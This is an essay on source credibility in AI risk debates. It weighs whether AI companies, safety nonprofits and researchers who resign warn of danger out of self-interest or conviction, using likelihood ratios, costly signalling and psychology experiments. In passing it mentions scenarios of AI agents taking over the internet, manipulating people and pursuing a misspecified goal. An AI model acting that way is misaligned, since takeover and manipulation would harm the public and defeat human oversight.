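Listeners can try to correct for a source's bias instead of ignoring the source. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran five experiments in which people judged the value of hypothetical used cars. Participants saw a guidebook price, estimates from people who had examined the car, or both. The people giving estimates were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral, and varied in how much they knew about mechanics. In Birnbaum and Stegner's preferred model, expertise affects how much weight an estimate gets, while bias leads people to adjust the estimate itself. Someone who hears $6,000 from the seller's friend might treat it as $5,500, and still give it a lot of weight if the friend is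 a good mechanic.

A listener could discount Hubinger's 10 percent in the same way, but it is unclear by how much. Car buyers have some idea of how far a seller's friends exaggerate and can look up the guidebook price, but there is no similar reference for the risk of extinction.

### How large the discount should be

A speaker's stake changes how often they would give a warning, which changes the warning's likelihood ratio. A listener's new odds are their prior odds multiplied by that ratio. A listener who starts with a probability of 5 percent has prior odds of 1 to 19.

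Suppose a neutral expert would warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. A warning would then multiply the listener's odds by 9, raising belief in the danger from 5 percent to 32 percent. An expert who profits from alarm might warn 95 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, so a warning would raise belief only to 8 percent. A third expert would be penalized for speaking, perhaps by losing a job, and so often keeps quiet. If that expert would warn 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 3 percent of the time if it were not, a warning would raise belief to 51 percent. These rates are illustrative, and the real ones for AI experts are unknown.

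| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Profits from warning | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Pays to warn | 60% | 3% | 20 | 51% | 2.1% |

The expert who profits is the least likely of the three to miss a real danger, and is unconvincing only because of false alarms. Critics therefore need to show that a company would probably have given the same warning about a safe technology, not just that it gains from warning. If the profiting expert's false alarm rate were 30 percent instead of 60, the warning would raise belief to 14 percent. At 90 percent, it would barely raise belief, to 5.3 percent.

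The last column of the table shows a less obvious result. An expert who profits from alarm has a strong incentive to warn, so that expert's silence is almost as reassuring as a neutral expert's. Someone who thinks Anthropic would exaggerate any danger it could find should therefore be somewhat reassured when it plays a danger down.

The discount also applies only to claims that rest on the speaker's word. Amodei cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company could have denied if it had never happened. His inferences from it about the next 6 to 12 months are much harder to check, so his motives matter more there.

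### Danger as advertising

Critics give three main reasons why AI companies would warn of danger whether or not it was real. One is that warnings are good advertising. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated promises and turns them into threats. Vinsel mainly criticized critics who believed the sales talk. Vice applied the idea to the sellers on a podcast page, writing that AI could ruin everyone, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

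Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and now invests in AI start-ups, made the accusation more directly. He told young founders in 2025 that talk of extinction was a "hype narrative" that made certain businesses look more powerful and helped them raise money.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to selected organisations, warning that it was unusually capable of cyberattacks. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to saying that a bomb is about to fall on you and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

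Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, since OpenAI sells competing models. But earlier that month, after someone had firebombed his home, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported. The two statements are consistent, because a warning can serve as advertising and still be true. How much to discount Anthropic's warning depends on whether the company would have described Mythos as dangerous, and held it back from most customers, if its own tests had shown nothing unusual.

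The accusation also fits some warnings better than others. A company that says its model is dangerously good at finding security flaws is also telling customers that the model can do something they might pay for. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence is unlikely to help sell Claude, though it might still impress investors who care only about how powerful the product will become.

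### Regulatory capture

David Sacks is the best-known proponent of the view that AI companies issue warnings in order to shape regulation. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, shared an essay in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, thought the attack was the culmination of a frustration that had been growing for months.

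Regulation that costs a company money can still help it if it hurts competitors more. A firm with billions in revenue could easily pay for required testing that costs $20 million a year, but the same requirement would bankrupt a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Ng made a similar point in 2023, when he told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

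After Amodei's essay in September 2026, Sacks added a second mechanism. Companies that agree to limit their pace are agreeing to limit competition, which antitrust law normally forbids. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks told the companies to stop asking the government to suspend that law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted them to remain liable for harm their products cause, and objected to an approval process that would replace that liability.

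In October, Sacks made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most advanced. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

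People can check this complaint without knowing anyone's motives by counting the companies above the threshold now and estimating how many will pass it in a few years, as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that rose with the state of the art would mostly apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, which would make regulatory capture less plausible. A fixed threshold would gradually apply to smaller firms too, though the drafters might not have thought of that.

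Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rebutted the original accusation and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took his side. Other defenders point to the harm Anthropic has suffered because of its warnings.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei believes what he says, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic because they would make its competitors adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

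Karpf is especially doubtful about the plan to put outside evaluators inside each company. He says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, he says, the money will have to come from funders who are invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they watch, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to let them in. He and Sacks, who agree on little else about regulation, both doubt the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator.

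These are good reasons not to let AI companies write their own rules, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AI is dangerous. A company that sincerely feared AI would ask for regulation and propose rules it could accept, and a cynical company would propose the same rules. So we can infer little about Anthropic's sincerity from the fact that its proposals suit it, and even less about whether AI is dangerous.

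### Distraction from present harms

Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An article in The Wire asked "why Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and answered partly that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat "requires far less sacrifice" from AI companies than dealing with the harm they already do.

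The claim that companies use extinction talk to distract people is partly an accusation about motives and partly a claim about effects. Companies might hope that such talk will distract people and be wrong, or it might distract people without anyone having planned it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several supposed effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives. For each, it considers whether discussion of existential risk causes the effect and whether the effect draws effort away from present harms. The executives, for example, were probably already prominent because of their power and resources. The paper does accept that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

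Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings about AI affect ordinary people's views of it. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants in the treatment groups saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment used all three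 measures.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

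The best support for the distraction claim comes from the second study, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). But in the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

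The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are not much evidence about institutions, because a legislator who worries equally about extinction and bias may still have time for only one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. The two causes don't always compete, though. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that rules aimed at present harms may also reduce existential risk.

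Extinction may not even be a good subject for someone who wants to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to raise public concern about AI, reported that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern, while campaigns centred on extinction had not led to lasting mobilisation. Coxon's resignation post, published ten months later, suggests that an extinction warning can spread very widely when an insider gives it. It is too early to know whether that attention will last.

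### Who pays for AI safety groups

Many warnings come from nonprofits, which have stakes too. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the organisation has given away $7 billion so far, mostly from the couple's fortune, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Only part of that goes to AI, because the organisation is also a large funder of global health and animal welfare.

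This funding gives safety groups a reason to warn. A group that exists to reduce the risk from AI would have trouble justifying its next grant if it concluded that the risk was negligible. These groups probably also have a knowledge bias, since researchers who think the danger is remote are less likely to apply for jobs there. Both problems can arise without anyone being dishonest, and both apply to any organisation devoted to a single problem, including groups that work on AI's present harms.

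But the same money gives them a reason to hold back, because much of it depends on the success of AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which raised more than $80 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the main individual donors are heavily exposed to AI company valuations and wonders what would happen to the field if those valuations crashed.

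Safety groups lost a donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and its bankruptcy led to demands for the return of grants from its charitable fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that groups that may receive money from Anthropic's staff remember this, although donations of legitimately earned shares should not carry the same risk.

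Outside investigators depend on this money too. Redwood Research, one of the two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly rises and falls with their valuations. People also move between the funders and the companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving the main funder of AI safety to help design the character of Anthropic's chatbot.

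So a safety group may gain when the public fears AI and lose when AI shares fall. One would expect such a group to warn freely about AI in general but to be gentler with the companies its donors have invested in, and perhaps gentlest with Anthropic. This is a guess based on incentives, and some evidence goes against it. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, and at the time of the listing Moskovitz said that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down.

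### People who profit from reassurance

The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. Suppose an executive whose company gains from fast AI development would call the technology safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 60 percent of the time if it were dangerous. The reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous from 5 percent to about 3 percent. If the listener also hears a warning from the profiting expert in the table, and neither speaker influences the other, the estimate returns to 5 percent.

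Many of the people who reassure the public about AI have such stakes. Nvidia's chief executive, who advised running as fast as possible, sells AI chips. Ng invests in AI start-ups, which strict regulation could hurt. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI. Sacks, who told CBS News "I think this is becoming a panic" in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, comes from venture capital. He now chairs the president's council of science advisers, so he may also have a political interest in the success of the administration's AI policy. They could also have knowledge biases, since investors, for example, spend much of their time listening to founders explain why their products will work.

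Political spending shows how much money each side has. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political committee set up to discourage AI regulation, which started with more than $100 million from AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each and that Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. But in the 2026 midterm elections, committees that wanted more AI regulation outspent those that wanted less, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

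Brockman's donation counts against the theory that OpenAI warns of danger to bring about regulation, because the company's president was paying to prevent much of it. But the committee supported a single federal law that would override state laws, so the company might still have wanted rules that suited it. OpenAI's leaders may also disagree with one another, or may want to be on good terms with whoever wins.

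In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted many of the posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He acknowledges that the groups warning about AI are also well funded, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

How evenly people apply that scepticism can matter more than how sceptical they are. A listener whose estimate starts at 5 percent might hear one warning and one reassurance, both from people with money at stake. If the listener ignores the warning as a sales pitch but treats the reassurance as a neutral expert's, with the rates in the table reversed, the estimate falls to 0.6 percent. If the listener ignores the reassurance and treats the warning as neutral, it rises to 32 percent. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the fiftyfold difference comes entirely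 from which speaker the listener distrusts.

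## The view that AI warnings cost those who give them and so deserve belief

A listener who trusts a warning less because the speaker profits from it should trust it more when the speaker loses by it. Defenders of the people who warn about AI say that many of them do lose by it, because they give up well-paid jobs, risk looking foolish, or ask governments to restrain the companies that employ them. If that is right, considering their motives should make listeners take the warnings more seriously.

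### The criminal who wanted stricter courts

The classic experiment on this appears in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, which the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966. Participants read a newspaper interview about how much power the courts should have. Some read an interview with a convicted drug smuggler, and others read one with a respected public official. Each speaker argued for stricter courts in one version and more lenient courts in another.

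When the smuggler argued for leniency, he failed to persuade participants, who even moved slightly away from his position. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter, cites the study to show that people see integrity in a speaker who argues against self-interest. The smuggler's standing was the same in both versions, so the difference was presumably due to whether participants thought he was sincere.

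A drug smuggler obviously had nothing to gain from stricter courts, but people disagree about whether those who warn about AI gain from doing so. Someone who thinks talk of extinction sells software will see Amodei as arguing for his own interest, like a smuggler asking for leniency. Someone who thinks it invites regulation and frightens customers will see him as arguing against it, like a smuggler asking for stricter courts. The experiment suggests that the second listener will find Amodei more convincing, but it can't show which listener is right about his interests.

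### When a cost makes a claim believable

An insincere person can claim to be sincere as easily as anyone else. A costly signal is an act that is believable because someone insincere would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In Spence's model, employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as degrees are easier for able people to get. If degrees were equally hard for everyone to get, employers could not use them to judge ability, however expensive they were.

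A similar condition applies to resignations. Let C be what a researcher gives up by resigning with a public warning, and let G be what the researcher personally gains, such as fame or a new job. A researcher who really fears the technology also gets a chance to reduce the danger, or at least to stop contributing to it. Call the value of that V. The resignation separates sincere people from insincere ones when

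G < C < G + V.

Suppose a researcher who resigns to warn about AI gives up $1 million and gains fame worth $200,000. Someone who didn't believe the warning would be $800,000 worse off by resigning, and so would stay in the job. Someone who did believe it would resign if getting it heard was worth more than $800,000 to them. But if the fame were worth $1.2 million, even someone who didn't believe the warning would resign, so giving up $1 million wouldn't show that the researcher was sincere.

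By this standard, signing a statement is usually weak evidence. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reports that in May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing did not require them to give anything up, and their companies went on building AI.

### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

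Alexander gives three reasons for thinking that AI companies did not invent the danger to make money: experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and inventing the danger would be a stupid way to run a business.

Alexander supports the first reason by citing a survey of researchers, most of them academics, and two famous scientists, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is fair for Bengio, who spent his career mainly at a university, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade. Hinton is better described as a former insider who no longer needed Google's approval when he gave his warning.

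Alexander also notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. But LeCun dismissed the danger for years before founding that company. If Amodei's earlier statements show that he isn't just promoting Anthropic, LeCun's earlier statements show that he isn't just promoting his start-up. (LeCun worked for Meta at the time, so he wasn't disinterested then either.)

The idea that AI is dangerous is older than the AI companies. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is a first-hand account by someone who had been close to the discussion since at least 2009, before any of the prominent AI companies existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same point in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. He called the theory that the warnings are a publicity stunt "demonstrably false", though he allowed that chief executives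 may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

This rules out the crudest version of the theory, in which marketing departments invented the danger. But a company can also adopt an old fear because it has become useful. Testing that requires comparing what particular people said before and after they had something to sell.

### What Amodei and Altman said earlier

Alexander's main example is a conversation on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was doing postdoctoral research in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei and two others met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit focused on the danger of superintelligence. The edited transcript, which runs to 62 pages, shows that Amodei was interested in the problem years before he could have profited from it.

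Amodei was also one of the less worried participants. According to the summary of disagreements in MIRI (2014), which all the participants approved, Yudkowsky described an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness and covers the universe with them. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions.

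The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), gives Amodei's reasons. He thought that an AI that confused smiles with happiness would have "a very brittle model of the world" and so would probably not work well enough to be dangerous. He suggested that a large fraction of the AIs that could end the world might first fail in a similar way. He doubted that AI built from systems like neural networks, whose workings nobody fully understands, would necessarily be dangerous. But he said it seemed dangerous for an AI to include people's reactions in its plans, and he proposed limiting how much an AI could remember, to make manipulation harder.

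Alexander's claim that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies is too strong in Amodei's case. In 2013 Amodei thought the problem was real but doubted several of the main arguments that it would be catastrophic. In 2026 he feared that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year.

His views in 2017 were closer to his present ones. He was then a researcher at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) describes him as concerned about AI risk, but also as thinking that the most valuable safety research would help with present problems too and could proceed like other machine learning research. In an interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would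 eventually work with an international body. Amodei proposed something quite close to this in September 2026, when Anthropic had a great deal to gain or lose.

Altman's early warnings are easier to find but harder to interpret, because he seems to have been planning an AI company at about the same time. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts* reproduces two posts, one on why people should fear machine intelligence and one on what to do about it. Altman published both less than a year before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. Capital Brief also quotes him telling a conference that year that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

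People tend to trust remarks not aimed at them. Macmillan describes a 1962 experiment by Walster and Leon Festinger in which participants listened to two graduate students talking in another room. Participants changed their attitudes more when they believed the students didn't know anyone was listening. The 2013 conversation was somewhat similar because Amodei had no customers to impress and was arguing with people who already cared about the problem, although he knew he was being recorded.

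Early statements of concern have a drawback as evidence, though. If Amodei had been as worried in 2013 as he is now, that would count strongly against the marketing theory, but it would also suggest that nothing he has seen since has affected his opinion. Goertzel made that complaint about Coxon. Because Amodei was doubtful at first and became alarmed as AI improved, his warning is better evidence that something has changed. But a cynic can also explain it more easily, since Amodei co-founded a company in the same years.

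### Whether warnings are bad for business

Alexander's third argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". He cites a New Yorker report in which Hedley recalled presenting the plan for a coalition to OpenAI's executives in 2017. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman could not see how it would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. If so, at least one executive with a strong interest in winning saw no commercial value in the idea.

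Other companies' behaviour also suggests that talking about extinction is not an obviously good way to sell AI. If it were, most companies that sell AI would presumably do it. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI's arrival, and Zuckerberg has been dismissive for years. Such talk may still be a good strategy for a company like Anthropic, whose reputation depends on being more careful than its competitors.

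Anthropic's record stock-market listing came only two months after Amodei wrote an essay asking the industry to slow down, so it is hard to argue that the warning did the company serious commercial harm. The listing doesn't show that the essay helped, because investors were also looking at Anthropic's revenue and models. Even proof that warning about AI was a foolish commercial strategy would not show that nobody had tried it, because executives make commercial mistakes.

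### What the people who left gave up

Individual resignations are a better test of this view than company statements, because it is easier to see what the person lost. Three of the best-known cases differ a good deal.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely. Alexander reports that Hinton put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 50 percent. But Hinton told the BBC that he also left because, at 75, it was time to retire. The money he gave up probably mattered little to him. Giving the warning hurt his pride more, because he was telling the world that his life's work might be a disaster. A cynic could reply that the warning also makes his work sound very important.

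Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, took a much clearer financial risk. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million, while the New York Times put the shares at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth. After the agreement became public, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he did not lose the money.

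Someone who merely wanted to leave could have signed, kept the shares and said nothing. If he had signed, he would have lost only the freedom to criticise OpenAI, so his refusal shows that he valued that freedom very highly and is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

Coxon's case is less clear. Alexander thinks he too probably gave up "millions of dollars in equity", but none of his Anthropic shares had vested. Coxon told Mills that employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest, and he had left after four. He gave up the first instalment, due two months later, and the chance to earn the rest.

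Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had promised him $4 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years. The first instalment would have been worth $500,000. The other $3.5 million was pay for the next three and a half years, and anyone who resigns gives up future pay. On those assumptions, "millions" is correct only if it includes that future pay. A larger grant, or a rise in the share price when Anthropic went public, would increase both amounts.

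The timing is still evidence of sincerity. If Coxon had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months, collected the first instalment and then published the same post when he resigned. Mills notes that other researchers who left AI companies over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Coxon may have hurried because he was frightened or because he couldn't stand the job any longer, but neither reason involves selling Claude.

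Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI. They would probably lose value if his warning led to a real slowdown, so in that case he was arguing against his interest, but they would gain value if it worked as an advertisement for AI. As with the chief executives, we have to judge what effect the warning has before we can say whether it was against his interest.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. A propagandist might have left out the first point, so including it makes him more believable, but it also means that his resignation is not evidence that the company had already cut corners.

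### Employees who stay

Most worried employees don't resign. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If the government agreed, the signers' own shares could lose value. But a signer who expected the government to do nothing would not have counted that as much of a cost.

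Signing with a thousand colleagues is also safer than speaking alone, so each signature is weaker evidence of conviction than a resignation, although there are far more signatures. Hubinger took a larger risk when he agreed with Coxon under his own name, but he kept his job, and a company that wants to look open about danger might not punish such remarks.

### The fear of crying wolf

People who warn of a danger also risk their reputations. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hesitate to warn about unlikely disasters. They found that people fear being blamed for wasting society's money if the disaster doesn't happen.

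In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 percent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Half the participants would have to warn publicly and half could warn anonymously, and decision-makers would take the warning seriously either way. On average, participants were less willing to warn in public than anonymously (4.56 versus 5.25 on a seven-point scale) and more concerned about being blamed (4.12 versus 2.90).

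In the next study, participants imagined a storm with either a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 percent chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was about a million in both cases. People were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously when the storm was unlikely. That makes sense if they were thinking about their reputations, since someone who warns of the unlikely storm will look wrong 99 times in 100.

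Caviola and colleagues found similar fears in groups whose warnings matter more. In the United States, 498 elected local officials preferred anonymity more strongly when warning of a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million in revenue than when warning of a 99 percent chance of losing $1 million. Similarly, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe AI risk than about a likely but smaller one (average worry of 3.56 versus 2.96). The fear is realistic, because people, including judges and lawyers, considered a warning less justified when the disaster did not happen.

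People were more willing to warn about an unlikely disaster if others had already done so, which fits the thousand signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*. Objective evidence of the danger also made them more willing. Giving a probability made warning easier too, because people thought better of a mistaken warner who had said the disaster was unlikely. Hubinger may have protected himself a little by saying "above 10 percent".

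The studies asked people to imagine giving a warning, and they might act differently in a real job. The effects were also moderate. Even in public, the average participant in the virus study was slightly above the middle of the scale, which means many would have spoken up anyway. But if experts keep some of their worries to themselves, their silence should reassure the public less.

The risk of embarrassment if a warning fails is only weak evidence that the warning is sincere. A costly signal has to be harder for a fraud to send than for an honest person, and here the difference is small. A forecaster who honestly believes there is a 10 percent chance of disaster expects to look foolish nine times in ten, while a fraud who believes there is no chance expects to look foolish every time. The risk deters people who have nothing to gain from warning and don't much care whether anyone listens,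 but not a fraud with enough to gain.

People who tell the public that AI will not cause human extinction can never be embarrassed by being wrong, because nobody would be left to object. They can easily be embarrassed within months if they say that an AI system won't leak data or crash a power grid. A company therefore risks more by giving assurances about ordinary safety than about extinction, and its assurances about ordinary safety deserve more credit for that reason.

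### What warners may gain

The clearest objection to this view is that it leaves out what people can gain by giving a warning. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, pointed out that Coxon had left a very well-paid job but predicted that he would probably have another one in AI safety within a week. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit after leaving OpenAI and appeared on Time magazine's list of influential people in AI. Donors fund such groups generously, and an expert who leaves an AI company on principle is attractive to employers.

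Approval from friends can matter more than money. Karpf thinks that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, a movement that began largely online, tries to reason more clearly and has worried about AI for many years. He says that members build their careers, fortunes and romantic relationships within it. A member who resigns from a job over the risk of human extinction may lose the respect of some strangers but gain that of nearly everyone they know. In such a group, it would be embarrassing to say that the danger was exaggerated. Engineers at a company where everyone is confident about the product could face similar pressure to agree with their colleagues.

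These rewards weaken the signal, but Coxon could not have relied on all of them. Alexander says that dozens of people have left AI companies to warn about the dangers, and hardly any of them got over 100 million views. An unknown researcher deciding whether to resign in early September 2026 would have had to treat fame as very unlikely. The next researcher to consider resigning has seen what happened to Coxon and can expect more attention. If dramatic resignations keep attracting so much attention, they will become weaker evidence of sincerity, even if the people resigning are just as honest.

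A company can also mean what it says and still benefit from saying it. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down alone, which would be a costly signal. A company that did so would lose money and probably its place in the race, so it would be much more believable. But refusing is not good evidence of bad faith. A sincere company might refuse because it thinks slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful rival, and an insincere one would refuse because it wants to keep selling. The companies' own explanation is convenient for them, so outsiders can't learn much from it.

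### Sincere people can be wrong

Karpf accepts most of what the defenders say about honesty. He thinks that Coxon and Hubinger believe their warnings and that the warnings are more than marketing. But he adds that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He sees them as ideologues who have talked one another into extreme conclusions, and he compares the rationalists to Scientologists.

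The comparison is unkind and doesn't show that the conclusions are false, but his distinction is right. A sacrifice can convince a listener that a speaker believes in a danger, but how strongly that belief supports the danger being real depends on how the speaker came to hold it. If people with a certain background would come to fear AI 80 percent of the time when it was dangerous and 60 percent of the time when it was not, a listener who thought there was a 5 percent chance of danger should raise that estimate only to about 6.6 percent, even with perfect proof that one of them was sincere. If they would come to fear safe AI only 20 percent of the time, the same proof should raise the estimate to about 17 percent. A larger sacrifice can't raise either figure, because the listener is already certain that the speaker is sincere.

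Karpf's explanation works less well for some of the people giving warnings, such as Hinton and Bengio, who made their careers in academic computer science and did not come out of the rationalist movement. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and had changed his mind. The influence of a social circle that has feared AI for decades can't easily explain that change. He was responding to the new systems, though he may have misjudged what they could do.

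The same reasoning applies to people who are not worried. Marcus has criticised AI companies for years and could have used the extinction warnings against them, but he rejects those warnings. This is some evidence that he is sincere, though he also has earlier statements to defend. A safety researcher who gave up a grant after deciding that the danger was small would be even more believable. Neither sacrifice would show that the person making it was right about the technology.

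## The view that people trust experts who share their values

Arguments about profit and sacrifice rest on the assumption that listeners try to work out what a speaker stands to gain. Many psychologists think listeners more often ask whether the speaker is on their side, which is a simpler question. This view mainly describes what people do. It is harder to say whether they are wrong to judge speakers this way, because people who disagree about the facts can have good reasons to disagree about who is an expert.

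### The same expert on either side

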